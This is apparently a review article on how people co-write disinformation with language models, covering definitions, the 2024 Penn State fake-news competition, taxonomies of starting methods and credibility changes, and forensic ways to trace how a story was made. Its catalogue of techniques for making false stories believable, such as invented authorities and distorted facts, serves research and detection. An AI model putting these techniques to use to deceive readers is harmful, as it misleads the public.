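# How people and language models produce disinformation together: strategies, revision practices and the evidence on them

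## What counts as disinformation made by people with AI

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. Since about 2020, people have been able to write it with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as by hand. Some type one request and publish the result. Others choose how to begin, ask for changes that make the draft more believable, compare versions and rewrite sentences themselves. Researchers have sorted these practices into categories based on a few older terms.

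### The basic terms

The European Commission's policy page *Online disinformation* separates disinformation from misinformation by motive. People spread disinformation to deceive or to secure economic or political gain. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent. The same sentence can therefore be disinformation when its inventor posts it and misinformation when a reader who believes it passes it on. An influence operation, by contrast, is an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, and its messages may be true.

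Fake news is a narrower category. *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) defines it as news articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false, and could mislead readers". This excludes honest reporting mistakes, which are unintentional, and conspiracy theories, which are hard to verify and usually start with people who believe them. It also excludes slanted reports that contain no outright falsehood, politicians' false statements, and rumours that did not begin in a news article.

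Satire is hard to classify. In July 2016 a website called WTOE 5 News reported that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. The site's "About" page described it as fantasy, but the article did not, and people shared the article more than a million times on Facebook. Allcott and Gentzkow count it as fake news because readers could take it for fact, so in practice one can classify a text by its likely effect on readers instead of by the writer's purpose.

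A mixed-truth story, which mixes false claims with accurate ones, fits the definition because a single made-up claim that can be checked makes an article false. The definition excludes articles that mislead only by how they arrange true statements, though these can be disinformation in the wider sense.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The text a person gives it is the prompt, which may be a few words or a whole article with instructions attached. A detector is a person or model that judges whether a story is false. People often use the same word for software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, but "machine-text classifier" is a less ambiguous name for that software.

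### Three questions that people confuse

Whether an article is false, whether a machine wrote it, and whether anyone meant to deceive are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Suppose a short article reports that the ducks of Little Marrow, an invented village, have learned to queue for bread. A villager might have written it by hand as a joke, or a local paper might have used a model to tidy up a true report.

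Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, pointed out that much earlier research treated all machine-written news as fake. They trained detectors on different mixtures of real and fake articles written by humans and by ChatGPT. A detector trained only on machine-written real articles and human-written fake ones caught just 4.41% of machine-written fakes, apparently because it had learned to treat machine prose as a sign of real news. When machine-written articles made up a third of the fakes in training, the figure rose to 98.04%. A detector whose training fakes were all machine-written made the opposite error, catching only 26.19% of human-written fakes. The detectors were small models by current standards and the articles came mostly from one collection, but any detector could learn the same shortcut if authorship is correlated with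 truth in its training data.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, observed that people write differently when they are trying to deceive, while a language model's style stays much the same whatever the motive behind the request. Stylistic analysis can help show where a text came from, but it therefore does poorly at separating honest from dishonest uses of a model.

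Tests on human readers also confuse authorship with legitimacy if they offer only "real" and "fake" as answers. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) gave 1,054 people two sliders for each news fragment, one for whether a human or a machine wrote it and one for whether it was legitimate or fake. Across 2,318 judgments, the authorship scores for human and machine text did not differ significantly. About 98% of the fragments came from models, so this comparison rests on very few human texts and is a less durable contribution than the two-slider design.

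Intent is the hardest of the three to establish. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), from EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, says it is often difficult or even impossible to tell deliberate from inadvertent deception. Language models make this harder because they produce falsehoods that nobody requested. A person who asks for a news item in good faith may receive invented dates, names and quotations, an error known as hallucination. These unintended falsehoods can be very hard to catch. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023), Chen and Shu showed such items to ten online workers, who spotted 9.6% of them on average, compared with 40.7% of false stories written by humans.

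Researchers who need to be sure of intent design their studies to ensure it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, adopted Allcott and Gentzkow's definition for a competition at Penn State University and required each entrant to explain why the submitted story was false. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), from the same group, instead count a text as fake news in *Many Ways to Be Fake* if it came from a process set up to fabricate or distort. This definition works for MANYFAKE, their collection of stories, because they generated the stories themselves. An investigator who finds an unsigned article online can't be sure of intent in this way and needs a process record, meaning evidence of how the text was made, such as a creator's account or a chat log.

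### What "collaborative" means

The amount of human involvement varies. At the least involved, a person makes a single request and publishes the result unedited. A more involved person reads the drafts and decides which to use. At the most involved, the person directs the model over many rounds, picks among versions and rewrites passages by hand. "Collaborative" describes all but the first case, to varying degrees.

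For organised campaigns, *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) takes the middle of the scale as the realistic case: a model drafts, and a person must approve each output, perhaps after light editing, before it goes online. The paper states when this is cheaper than writing by hand:

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Here w is the writer's hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, so the right-hand side is the cost of one human-written post. On the left, α is how many times faster reviewing is than writing, IC is the cost of running the model for one output, and p is the share of outputs that are usable. If running the model costs almost nothing, the condition becomes αp > 1. A reviewer who works five times as fast as a writer then saves money if more than one draft in five is usable. Heavy rewriting lowers α and reduces the saving.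 *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a study of 30 models, similarly says that extensive editing could bring the cost back to that of hiring people to write.

The number of messages someone sends to a model is a poor guide to their place on the scale. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) offers a vocabulary for disclosing AI use that also works well for describing deceptive writing. It grades how a text was generated, from a simple prompt through a detailed one to an iterative conversation or a multi-step pipeline. It separately grades who controlled the process, how thoroughly anyone reviewed the text, and whether the process can be reconstructed. Control needs its own grade because one person can hold a long conversation with a model and accept every suggestion, while another can get exactly the intended story from two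 precise prompts.

A reader also cannot recover the position from the finished text. Conventional machine-text classifiers label a text as either human or machine, although *MixDetect* (2026) notes that AI editing ranges from grammar fixes to substantial rewriting. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead use four classes: human-written, low AI involvement (surface polish), high AI involvement (reorganised structure) and fully AI-generated. They label each text by how it was made, because they consider involvement a property of the writing process that a classifier's score does not directly reveal. Their classes measure something slightly different from collaboration, since a model can supply every word of a story while a person makes most of the decisions about it.

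The term "human-LLM" is also used more loosely. Wang and colleagues describe several earlier collections of "human-LLM" fake news that researchers made by having a model add false sentences to real articles or merge a real article with a fake one. The text mixes human and machine material, but it is little evidence of what a person trying to fool readers would choose to do.

### From tasks to practices

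The first influential classification sorted disinformation by task. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (Buchanan et al., 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

| Task | What it involves | What the team found with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative reiteration | Varied short messages on one theme | Excelled with little human involvement |
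| Narrative elaboration | A medium-length story from a short prompt such as a headline | Performed well; further training made it consistent |
| Narrative manipulation | Rewriting a news article from a new perspective | Performed reasonably well in a small test |
| Narrative seeding | New narratives that could form the basis of conspiracy theories | Mimicked the style easily; effect on followers unclear |
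| Narrative wedging | Messages aimed at particular groups, to prompt action or widen divisions | A human-machine team produced credible messages in minutes |
| Narrative persuasion | Changing people's views, sometimes with tailored messages | Messages that humans selected shifted survey answers |

The last two rows depend on what Buchanan and colleagues call a human-machine team, in which a person writes the prompts and edits or selects the output. In one survey, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had chosen. Such a result measures the combined effect of the model and the people choosing, so we can't tell how much each contributed. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and its testers already regarded their results as a low-end estimate, so the scores are more out of date than the list of tasks.

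*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* turned reiteration and wedging, two tasks from the 2021 account, into standard tests, partly because both call for short outputs that researchers can evaluate in bulk. For reiteration, the model had to write headlines supporting a given thesis about COVID-19 or climate change. Tests of this kind leave out the human editor, who had a prominent role in the 2021 account, when generating the text.

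CSET's RICHDATA framework divides a whole disinformation campaign into stages. Operators study an audience, set up accounts and personas, produce content, release and amplify it, then engage with targets and try to get them to act. Writing the text is only one stage, so a study that looks only at articles misses the others. This fits Buchanan and colleagues' advice that defenders focus on infrastructure, such as fake accounts, instead of trying to determine who or what wrote a message.

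Chen and Shu moved the question to how the text came about. Their full taxonomy has five dimensions: the type of misinformation, its subject area, its source, the user's intent and the kind of error. The second and fifth of these say what a story is about and what is wrong with it; the "source" dimension carries the classification by generation method:

- Hallucination: the model produces falsehoods that the user did not ask for.
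- Arbitrary generation: the user asks for misinformation and supplies at most a subject or type.
- Controllable generation: the user supplies a sentence or passage, and the model paraphrases it, rewrites it, expands it into an article or manipulates its facts.

Chen and Shu's scheme explains far more about how a text was made than a task label does. Two articles that serve the same purpose in a campaign may have different starting points, such as a bare topic and an accurate report. But Chen and Shu devised the methods from plausible scenarios and tested each as a single instruction. Their scheme doesn't cover people who read the first draft, dislike it and try again.

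Later work filled that gap by recording what people did. Wang and colleagues read how creators in the 2024 competition described their own process, and identified four primary strategies for getting a story out of the model and seven secondary ones for improving it. The secondary list mixes changes to the story's content, such as adding a made-up quotation, with ways of working, such as asking for several versions and keeping one. *Many Ways to Be Fake* separates these, with different levels for optimisation, iteration and final manual editing. Combining iteration with manual editing, and counting the primary strategies, gives three layers, each sorted by what people do.

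| Layer | What it records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Starting method | How a person first gets a false story from the model | Direct prompting, false statement expansion, fact distortion, style imitation |
| Credibility change | What the person has added or altered to make the draft more believable | Authority referencing, contextual enhancement, fact injection, style adjustment |
| Revision practice | How the person reworks the draft or chooses a version | Iterative refinement, multiple-output selection, manual revision |

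Among the starting methods, the 2024 study calls direct prompting "direct instruction," fact distortion "fact-driven distortion," and style imitation "narrative imitation."

One story can have labels from every layer. Someone might have a model build an article around the false claim that the Little Marrow ducks queue for bread, which is false statement expansion. Quoting a non-existent Institute of Pond Behaviour is authority referencing, and keeping the best of three versions is multiple-output selection. A reader who has only the article can check whether the institute exists but can't see the two discarded versions, which are only in the process record, if they were kept at all.

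## How the strategies were observed: the 2024 Penn State competition

All eleven categories in these three layers come from one set of process records, in which entrants in the Penn State competition described their own work. Wang and colleagues held the competition in spring 2024 and published the results in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. An earlier version of the paper, *The Reopening of Pandora's Box* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reported the same frequencies but did not name the university.

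### The event and its rules

The competition was open to students, staff and faculty. Wang and colleagues recruited through targeted outreach and describe the participants as volunteers with a strong interest in generative AI. They received 252 stories from 110 people, a little over two each on average. There was no limit on entries, and the paper doesn't report how many each person submitted, so a few people may have submitted much of the collection. A separate group of 84 people then tried to tell the false stories from real ones.

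Entrants could write about anything and add a picture, which they did for 63 stories. Each story had to be verifiably false when checked against public information, although Wang and colleagues concede that some stories may be borderline or could later come true. Each story also came with a document that had to name the model, describe the process and explain the falsehood.

The three winning stories earned $500, $300 and $200. Penn State announced beforehand that the prizes would go to the stories that fooled the most readers, but Wang and colleagues write in the main text of their paper that an expert panel chose the winners for persuasiveness and impact. Only three people read each story, so many stories probably tied, which may be why a panel decided. The announced rule matters more for studying strategies, because entrants had it in mind as they wrote.

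The dates also differ. The paper describes a four-week competition, while the organisers' *Fake-a-thon* page, from the Penn State Center for Socially Responsible AI, gives 1 to 5 April 2024. Penn State asked for stories between 1 and 4 April and scheduled a four-hour session to read them on the 5th. The four weeks may include recruitment or later work. If the shorter dates are right, entrants had four days to submit, which leaves much less time for long revision.

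### Tools and topics

Most entrants used ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues count 211 uses of it, 25 of Google's Gemini, 8 of Microsoft Copilot and 1 of a model from the French company Mistral, plus 11 cases in which the entrant named no tool. The total is 256 for 252 stories because people could use more than one tool. Copilot also ran on OpenAI's models, so 219 of the 245 named uses involved OpenAI's models. The count doesn't separate versions. In April 2024, "ChatGPT" could mean the free GPT-3.5 or the stronger GPT-4, which was available to subscribers.

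To find the topics, the researchers first ran software that groups texts by similarity. It produced seven clusters and left about 40 stories unassigned. Two coders then independently reviewed the stories by hand, and a second review refined the assignments. This manual work added an eighth topic. Another 21 stories fit no topic, some because of their low quality, and the researchers excluded them.

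| Topic | Share of stories | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | 19.84% | 50 |
| Politics and policy | 13.49% | 34 |
| Entertainment and media | 13.49% | 34 |
| Local and community news | 12.70% | 32 |
| AI and technology | 12.30% | 31 |
| Global affairs | 8.33% | 21 |
| Medical and clinical studies | 7.94% | 20 |
| COVID-19 and public health | 3.57% | 9 |

The paper gives only percentages, but each corresponds to a whole number of stories out of 252. These counts add up to 231, which leaves the 21 stories that fit no category.

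The 32 local stories stand out because collections of fake news usually consist of broader narratives. Wang and colleagues suggest that creators may prefer stories that suit a particular context and feel relatable to the audience. A simpler explanation is that entrants knew their readers would be other people at Penn State, and a story about the campus or the town was a sensible way to fool them. Someone with a national audience would have less reason to write one. The setting probably influenced other topics. Science was the most common topic in a competition held at a research university, and the Penn State Center for Socially Responsible AI had suggested the presidential election, climate change, and health and medicine as example topics.

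### From accounts to categories

Entrants described their process in their own words, and the researchers derived categories from these descriptions through thematic analysis. In this method, an analyst reads all the accounts and gives a short label to each passage that describes a choice. For instance, if an entrant wrote that they had changed an invented expert's name by hand because it sounded made up, the label might be "manual revision". The analyst then merges labels for similar choices into themes and rereads the accounts to check whether the themes fit. Because the researchers don't fix the categories in advance, entrants can report steps that the researchers hadn't thought of.

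Wang and colleagues don't report how many people coded the strategies, whether they worked independently, how closely they agreed or how they settled disagreements. Two people independently coded the topics, but the paper gives no agreement figure for that analysis either. It gives more detail about the pictures. Software for detecting AI-generated images and one author each labelled every picture, and another author resolved the differences.

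An agreement figure is the share of cases in which coders working separately choose the same label, often adjusted for chance matches. Without one, it is hard to know how much the frequencies depend on one person's judgment, which some of these categories require. For example, the paper illustrates false statement expansion with a request that also asks for research and quotations. One coder might record only the starting method, while another might add authority referencing. Direct prompting can also include a style constraint, which a second coder might count as style adjustment too. A few such decisions would barely change a category with 116 stories, but fact injection has five, so coding two stories differently would change its count by 40%.

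Nobody has published a figure for how consistently the Penn State coders identified strategies in the accounts they read. *Many Ways to Be Fake*, by Wang and colleagues, reports 93.5% agreement, but for a different task. Two researchers each reviewed 480 model-generated articles, 80 for each of six ways of making a story false, and judged whether each article carried out its intended strategy, which they already knew. That is easier than deciding which strategies a stranger's account describes.

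### How often each strategy appeared

The counts below again come from multiplying the published percentages by 252.

| Layer | Category | Share of stories | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting method | False statement expansion | 46.03% | 116 |
| Starting method | Direct prompting | 26.59% | 67 |
| Starting method | Style imitation | 17.06% | 43 |
| Starting method | Fact distortion | 11.51% | 29 |
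| Credibility change | Style adjustment | 24.21% | 61 |
| Credibility change | Authority referencing | 20.24% | 51 |
| Credibility change | Contextual enhancement | 7.54% | 19 |
| Credibility change | Fact injection | 1.98% | 5 |
| Revision practice | Iterative refinement | 22.22% | 56 |
| Revision practice | Manual revision | 9.13% | 23 |
| Revision practice | Multiple-output selection | 4.37% | 11 |

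One story can have several labels, so the shares add up to about 191%, or 481 labels on 252 stories. The starting methods alone add up to 101.19%, or 255 labels, so some entrants must have combined two ways of starting. The true overlap is probably larger than three labels, because the researchers excluded a very small number of poor entries from every category but apparently still divided by 252.

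The seven credibility changes and revision practices account for 226 labels, equal to just under 90% of the number of stories. At least 26 stories therefore have none of them, and the number must be higher if entrants often used two or three on the same story. Wang and colleagues say that combining strategies was common, but their chart of combinations only pairs starting methods with the other seven. It doesn't show how often, for instance, someone who added invented authorities also went through several rounds of refinement. Adding the shares for style adjustment and authority referencing also doesn't show that 44% of entrants used one or the other, because some may have used both.

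Coders recorded revision in at most 36% of the stories. The three revision practices have 90 labels in total, and the share would be lower if any story had more than one of them. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang and colleagues describe iterative editing as commonly observed in the competition. Iterative refinement was one of the more frequent practices, but coders recorded it in fewer than a quarter of the stories.

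### How far the figures can be trusted

The table counts what people reported, which may differ from what they did. An entrant who generated three versions and discarded two might not have mentioned it, and someone who corrected a single odd name might not have called it revision. Others may have described unplanned work as a deliberate strategy. Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers checked the accounts against chat logs.

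This problem affects the categories unevenly. Invented quotations stay in the article, so a researcher could compare the text with the account. But the text wouldn't show whether the person or the model was responsible, because models often put quotations into news stories without being asked. Discarded drafts leave no trace in the article and hand edits usually leave very little, so the revision counts are the most likely to be too low. The 23 stories with manual revision are best read as a rough minimum. Chat logs would have recorded the requests and rejected versions, but not any changes a person made after copying the text into another program.

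The sample is also narrow. Wang and colleagues do not report the age group of either the writers or the readers, and they report occupation, gender and AI use for the 84 readers but not for the 110 writers. It is therefore unclear whether the writers were experienced chatbot users or first-time users, which could easily affect how much they revised.

Some people entered more than one story, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 252 stories from different people. If the stories were independent random draws, the 95% margin of error around the 46.03% figure for false statement expansion would be about 6 percentage points either way. If each entrant used the same method every time, there would be only 110 independent observations, and the margin would be at least 9 points. Neither margin accounts for the entrants being volunteers, which is probably a bigger source of error.

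The competition's rules may also have affected how often each strategy appeared. Entrants had to explain what was false in their stories, which may have favoured false statement expansion over subtler distortions of true facts, because a story built around one plainly false claim is easy to defend as verifiably false. The prizes rewarded believability, whereas people running a campaign may care more about speed and volume and so have less reason to polish each article. They may also want a model's help with planning. In a separate study, *Sword and Shield* (2025), participants called "Disinformers" used a chatbot to produce disinformation and also asked it how to advance their agenda. The Penn State entrants only had to deliver a finished story, so their accounts were unlikely to reveal much planning of that kind.

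Wang and colleagues later described the starting methods as strategies "observed in real-world AI-supported fake news generation". The description is fair in that real people chose the methods without a script, but the same paper acknowledges that actors with a political or social agenda might work differently. Wang and colleagues expect the strategies to be "somewhat universal", with most of the variation in the target or topic. This is plausible for the categories, since one honest account is enough to show that a practice exists, but the frequencies need much stronger support. An investigator who finds a suspicious article has no good reason to assume a 46% chance that its author began with a false statement.

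The age of the models is another reason for caution. Entrants in 2024 used chatbots whose drafts often needed help, and some of the manual revision replaced unnatural phrases, fake-sounding names and unrealistic places. Current models write more convincing first drafts, so people may now make fewer of these repairs. People may also ask for more versions, since producing and comparing them has become much easier. No one has repeated the competition with newer models and published comparable frequencies, so we can only guess whether each practice has become more or less common.

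## Identifying how a false story was started

Starting methods differ in the material a person gives the model before the first draft. This may be a topic, a false claim, a set of true facts or a whole article. The length of the request, the number of messages and anything the person does to the draft afterwards don't change the method.

### What the person supplies

| Starting method | What the person supplies | Who supplies the central falsehood | Invented example |
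|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | A topic, a style or both | The model | Someone asks for a surprising local story about ducks, and the model makes one up |
| False statement expansion | A specific false claim | The person | Someone supplies the claim that the Little Marrow ducks queue for bread, and the model builds an article around it |
| Fact distortion | True facts or an accurate report | Either | Someone supplies the village's real duck count, and the model writes an article that misuses it |
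| Style imitation | An existing article to serve as a pattern | Either | Someone supplies a true report of the village flower show, and the model writes a similar one about a duck parade that never took place |

These definitions come from the Penn State study, and Wang and colleagues tightened some of them for MANYFAKE. The Penn State study defines direct prompting as a simple instruction that limits the topic or style. The MANYFAKE definition adds that the person provides no facts or context, which makes direct prompting much easier to distinguish from false statement expansion.

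Some of the example requests that Wang and colleagues print from the competition contain no instruction to deceive. Their example of direct prompting asks for a story that the entrant could submit to a newspaper. Chen and Shu classify an almost identical request under hallucination. The Penn State example of fact distortion supplies real statements about Roe v. Wade, the overturned US Supreme Court ruling on abortion, and asks for an article in the voice of a feminist journalist, but it doesn't ask for any change to the facts. The coders presumably relied on the rest of the entrant's account, so someone who has only a log of the first request may be able to tell what the person supplied but not whether they meant to deceive anyone.

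Three of the four methods have close counterparts in Chen and Shu's scheme. Direct prompting corresponds to arbitrary generation, false statement expansion to expanding a misleading sentence, and fact distortion to manipulating a factual passage. Their scheme has no category for imitation, but it has two for people who supply a false passage and ask the model to reword it, which the Penn State categories don't clearly cover.

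### The three forms of fact distortion

The Penn State study treated fact distortion as a single method. For MANYFAKE, Wang and colleagues divided it into three forms. Suppose that Little Marrow's pond really has 40 ducks:

- **Minor misrepresentation** changes a detail of a true claim. The article reports 60 ducks.
- **Fact mismatch** puts a true claim in a context that belongs to something else. The article reports 40 ducks, but presents them as the result of a breeding scheme that a neighbouring village ran.
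- **Contextual fabrication** puts a true claim in a context that never existed. The article reports 40 ducks and says that a visiting duchess counted them.

A coder can separate the forms by first checking whether the article altered the true claim. If it did, the form is minor misrepresentation. If the claim is intact, the coder checks whether the surrounding events happened somewhere else, which indicates a mismatch, or never happened, which indicates a fabricated context. Finding the neighbouring village's breeding scheme proves a mismatch, but failing to find it is only weak evidence of fabrication. Coders who can't trace a context will tend to call it fabricated, and some of those cases will be mismatches with an obscure origin.

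The published definition of minor misrepresentation covers small, subtle alterations but doesn't specify how small they must be. Changing a count of 40 ducks to 60 seems to fit, while changing it to 40,000 probably doesn't, even though the act is the same. A project that needs consistent labels would have to set its own limit.

Fact mismatch also doesn't fit every definition of fake news. To produce it, the MANYFAKE team gave the model a true claim and background on a related subject that didn't belong with it. Both parts can be accurate, with only the link between them false. If the article states that the breeding scheme produced the 40 ducks, that sentence is verifiably false. If it only mentions the scheme and the ducks in neighbouring paragraphs, it misleads by placing them together, which Allcott and Gentzkow's definition excludes. MANYFAKE's process-based definition includes both kinds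 of article.

Unlike the four starting methods, which describe what a person did, these forms describe what is wrong with an article. Anyone can therefore assign a form by comparing the article with its source, without a record of the writing process, but the comparison doesn't establish a motive.

### Decision rules for hard cases

**A short request that contains a false claim** is false statement expansion. The Penn State paper's example is a one-sentence request for an article about scientists discovering how dinosaurs really sounded. The request refers to a discovery that nobody had made, so it isn't direct prompting, even though it is brief and names a topic and a word count. A request belongs in this category if a fact-checker could mark anything in it as false. For example, "the Little Marrow ducks' new habit of queuing for bread" contains a claim even though it isn't a full sentence,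 whereas "ducks in Little Marrow" only names a subject.

A person might also ask the model for several ideas, choose one and have the model write it up. Neither paper gives a rule for coding this case. The most workable choice is to code the request that produced the first full draft, which makes the story false statement expansion, and to note separately that the model invented the claim. Coding by the origin of the claim would make the same story direct prompting. Either choice is defensible, but a study that mixes them will count the same kind of story under both categories, so its frequencies will mean very little.

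**A request that names a style** counts as imitation only if the person also supplies an example to imitate. Asking for a story in the style of a parish newsletter, without attaching one, is direct prompting with a style constraint. If the person asks for that style once a draft exists, the request is style adjustment, one of the credibility changes.

**Imitation that carries over facts** is harder to code, partly because the two papers use different names for it. The Penn State study calls it "narrative imitation" and defines it as supplying an article, a link or a collection of real and fake news, intended to give the model more context, so that it can create a similar but false story. MANYFAKE calls it "style imitation", which suggests that only tone and structure carry over. However, the MANYFAKE team gave the model a link to a published news article. Because the article already contained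 a topic, claim and context, the team did not supply these separately, and facts could carry over along with the style.

A coder can resolve most of these cases by comparing the events the two articles describe. A new article that describes a different event in the manner of the original is imitation, while one that describes the same event with details changed is fact distortion, however closely its prose follows the source. Some articles do both and should get both labels. The Penn State coders evidently allowed this, but MANYFAKE gives every article exactly one method, so it can't be used to measure how often the two methods overlap.

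The papers also differ in which articles people could imitate. The MANYFAKE team kept only links to established news outlets, while Penn State entrants could supply fake stories. If someone supplies a false article and the new article keeps its central claim, "false statement expansion" describes how the story was started better than "imitation" does.

**True facts in a false story** may have been supplied before the first draft or added after it. In fact distortion, the person supplies them at the start and the article distorts them. Fact injection is a credibility change in which someone adds true facts to an existing draft and they stay true. The Penn State name for this category, "post-prompt fact injection", made the timing explicit. MANYFAKE drops "post-prompt" but still applies the change only to existing drafts. Contextual fabrication and contextual enhancement also differ in timing,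 since fabrication shapes the first draft and enhancement adds detail to it.

A person's first request may include both a false claim and some accurate background, and the background may stay unchanged in the story. This case falls between the definitions, but false statement expansion is the best label. The facts were supplied too early for injection, and nobody distorted them. MANYFAKE supports this label, because its version of false statement expansion gives the model context along with the false claim.

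### What a finished article can show

Fact distortion is the easiest method to investigate without a process record, because the true material usually exists elsewhere. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. It then began to use a language model, and searches for snippets of its text found no matches. Wack and colleagues could still often match a story to an article on one of a few other sites. The two had the same facts, people, quotations and media, and appeared on the same day.

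An investigator who finds such a match can compare the two texts. Changed numbers suggest minor misrepresentation, and an accurate claim placed in a new context suggests one of the other two forms. If the rewritten version only adds hostile opinion, it may be propaganda without being fact distortion. Imitation also has a source, but if only the style was copied, there are no shared names or figures to search for, so the original is very hard to find unless the investigator already suspects a particular outlet.

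A mixture of true and false statements isn't enough to identify fact distortion. Wang and colleagues label the example article they print from MANYFAKE as false statement expansion. It reports that the Three Stooges, an American comedy act, performed at half-time in the first Super Bowl, but the date, the stadium and the two university marching bands are real. A reader who checked those details could reasonably conclude that someone had inserted a false detail into an accurate account of the game. A model can supply true background from its training, so accurate details may come from the person, the model or a later revision.

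Direct prompting and false statement expansion are harder still to tell apart, because they can yield the same article. The reason is general to language models. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, describe the relation between prompts and responses as many-to-many: one prompt can produce many texts, and many prompts can produce nearly the same text. For a response y, they define the set of prompts that could account for it as

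X_y = { x : S(P(· | x), y) ≤ ε }

Here P(· | x) is the model's distribution of responses to prompt x, S measures how far those responses are from y, and ε is the difference the investigator will tolerate. Reconstructing a prompt means finding a member of this set, which need not be the prompt the person used. If the set for the duck article contains both a bare request for a duck story and a request that includes the queuing claim, the investigator can't tell from the text which one the person used.

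Suhail and colleagues trained a second model to work backwards from a response to possible prompts. In their tests on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, it outperformed earlier methods. It could also reconstruct prompts from GPT-4o's responses. It can return several different prompts for one response, which is useful for studying a model but makes it hard to tell what a particular person typed. The reconstruction would presumably be less reliable if someone later edited the response by hand.

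The text can still be evidence for one method over another. A model asked only for a duck story could write almost anything, so an article with a very peculiar central claim is more probable if the person supplied that claim. Earlier appearances of the claim also suggest that the person supplied it. The false claims in MANYFAKE came from Snopes, a fact-checking website, so a search for the Three Stooges story would show that the claim was older than the article. But a model can also repeat a rumour from its training data without anyone supplying it.

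Newer detection tools address related questions. *IdeaLens* (2026) classifies whether a document's ideas came from AI, using an outline paraphrased to remove the author's wording. On 500 documents labelled human and 500 labelled AI, it separated the two groups with a score of 0.995, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This method could eventually help show who supplied a false claim, but an article made by false statement expansion may contain one human idea and a page of machine-made detail, which is much harder to classify than the test documents. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) models the creator and the editor of a text as separate roles. A model can be the creator in both direct prompting and false statement expansion, so these roles don't show whether the person began with a topic or a claim.

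### When a process record is needed

Published articles sometimes contain accidental traces of how they were written. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 websites belonging to the pro-Russian influence operation Storm-1516. It searched for leaks, meaning traces of the instructions or the model's replies that the operators had failed to remove, and found at least one on 50 of the sites. One article still contained a ten-point checklist written by the model, according to which it had extracted an existing article, rewritten it in French, kept its essence and characters, and added criticism of the French and Ukrainian presidents. The checklist shows that the operators started from existing text. This would be fact distortion only if the source was accurate and the new version falsified it, which the checklist doesn't show.

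Leaks appear in a much smaller share of articles than of websites. Icard and colleagues counted 238 cases across three types, or about 9% of the collection. Only 115 were comments by the model on its task or source, the type most likely to reveal how a story was started. The others were stray English phrases and claims to expertise that the model made as part of a role. These counts are approximate because one model searched for the leaks and nobody compared its results with human labels. The checklist also shows that the model removed references to other media, so an article that cites no source may still have had one.

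Deliberately marking text as machine-written would not show how a false story was started. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) argues that such a mark does not reveal the model's intellectual role, and proposes keeping a log of the dialogues, sources, changes of direction and corrections. Everything the person gave the model before the first draft, including attachments and links, is the most important part of the log for identifying how the story was started. People who write disinformation have little reason to publish such a log, so investigators mostly depend on leaks, confessions and whatever records the model's provider keeps.

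Even a complete log should be checked against the article. Researchers who checked a sample of first drafts for MANYFAKE found 17 in which the model had corrected the false statement it was supposed to spread. The logs for those drafts would show false statement expansion, but the articles were not the intended fake news.

Where no record exists, it may be more honest to use a coarser label. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how much work machine-written misinformation creates for fact-checkers, uses only two categories: "fabrication", which starts from a topic, and "rewrite", which starts from a factual article. The scheme has no obvious place for a false claim supplied by a person, since its topics are neutral labels. But an investigator can often find out whether a story has a factual source, which is the distinction behind the two categories. For rewrites, Huang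 and colleagues also have the model list the changes it made, a record that articles found online almost never include. An investigator who finds a matching source can compare the two texts. One who finds none should record "no source found" and leave the starting method open, because the source may have disappeared or appeared in another language.

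## Identifying what was added to make a story believable

A person can make a first draft more believable by adding material or changing how it reads. The clearest evidence of such a change is a log in which the person asks for it. Two successive drafts are nearly as good, because an investigator can compare them and list the new sentences. A finished article is much weaker evidence, because a quotation from a professor who doesn't exist, for example, may already have been in the first draft. An investigator who has only the article should record that it "contains an invented source" and keep the label "authority referencing" for cases with evidence that a person added the source or asked for it.

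Suppose the first draft says only that the ducks of Little Marrow have learned to queue for bread. Each of the four credibility changes would add something different for a fact-checker to test.

| Credibility change | What the new draft adds | What a checker can test |
|---|---|---|
| Authority referencing | Dr Ada Puddle of the Institute of Pond Behaviour calls the queue "remarkably orderly" | Whether Puddle and the institute exist, and whether she said this |
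| Contextual enhancement | The queue forms at 8.15 each morning beside a blue bench | Whether anyone can confirm the time, the place and the bench |
| Fact injection | Mallards often live on village ponds | Whether this is true, and whether it supports the claim about queuing |
| Style adjustment | A headline, a dateline and a sober tone | Only the claims that remain once the checker ignores tone and layout |

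### Authority referencing

In the Penn State study, Wang and colleagues describe authority referencing as making up citations or quotations, often from well-known people, reputable sources or authorities that don't exist. The MANYFAKE definition is nearly the same but also covers other kinds of attribution. Both definitions require something invented, but the authority can be real, so a made-up quotation from a real professor counts.

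Readers can't investigate most claims themselves, so they reasonably rely on people who know the subject. A citation also gives the impression that the writer did some research and that anyone could look up the source.

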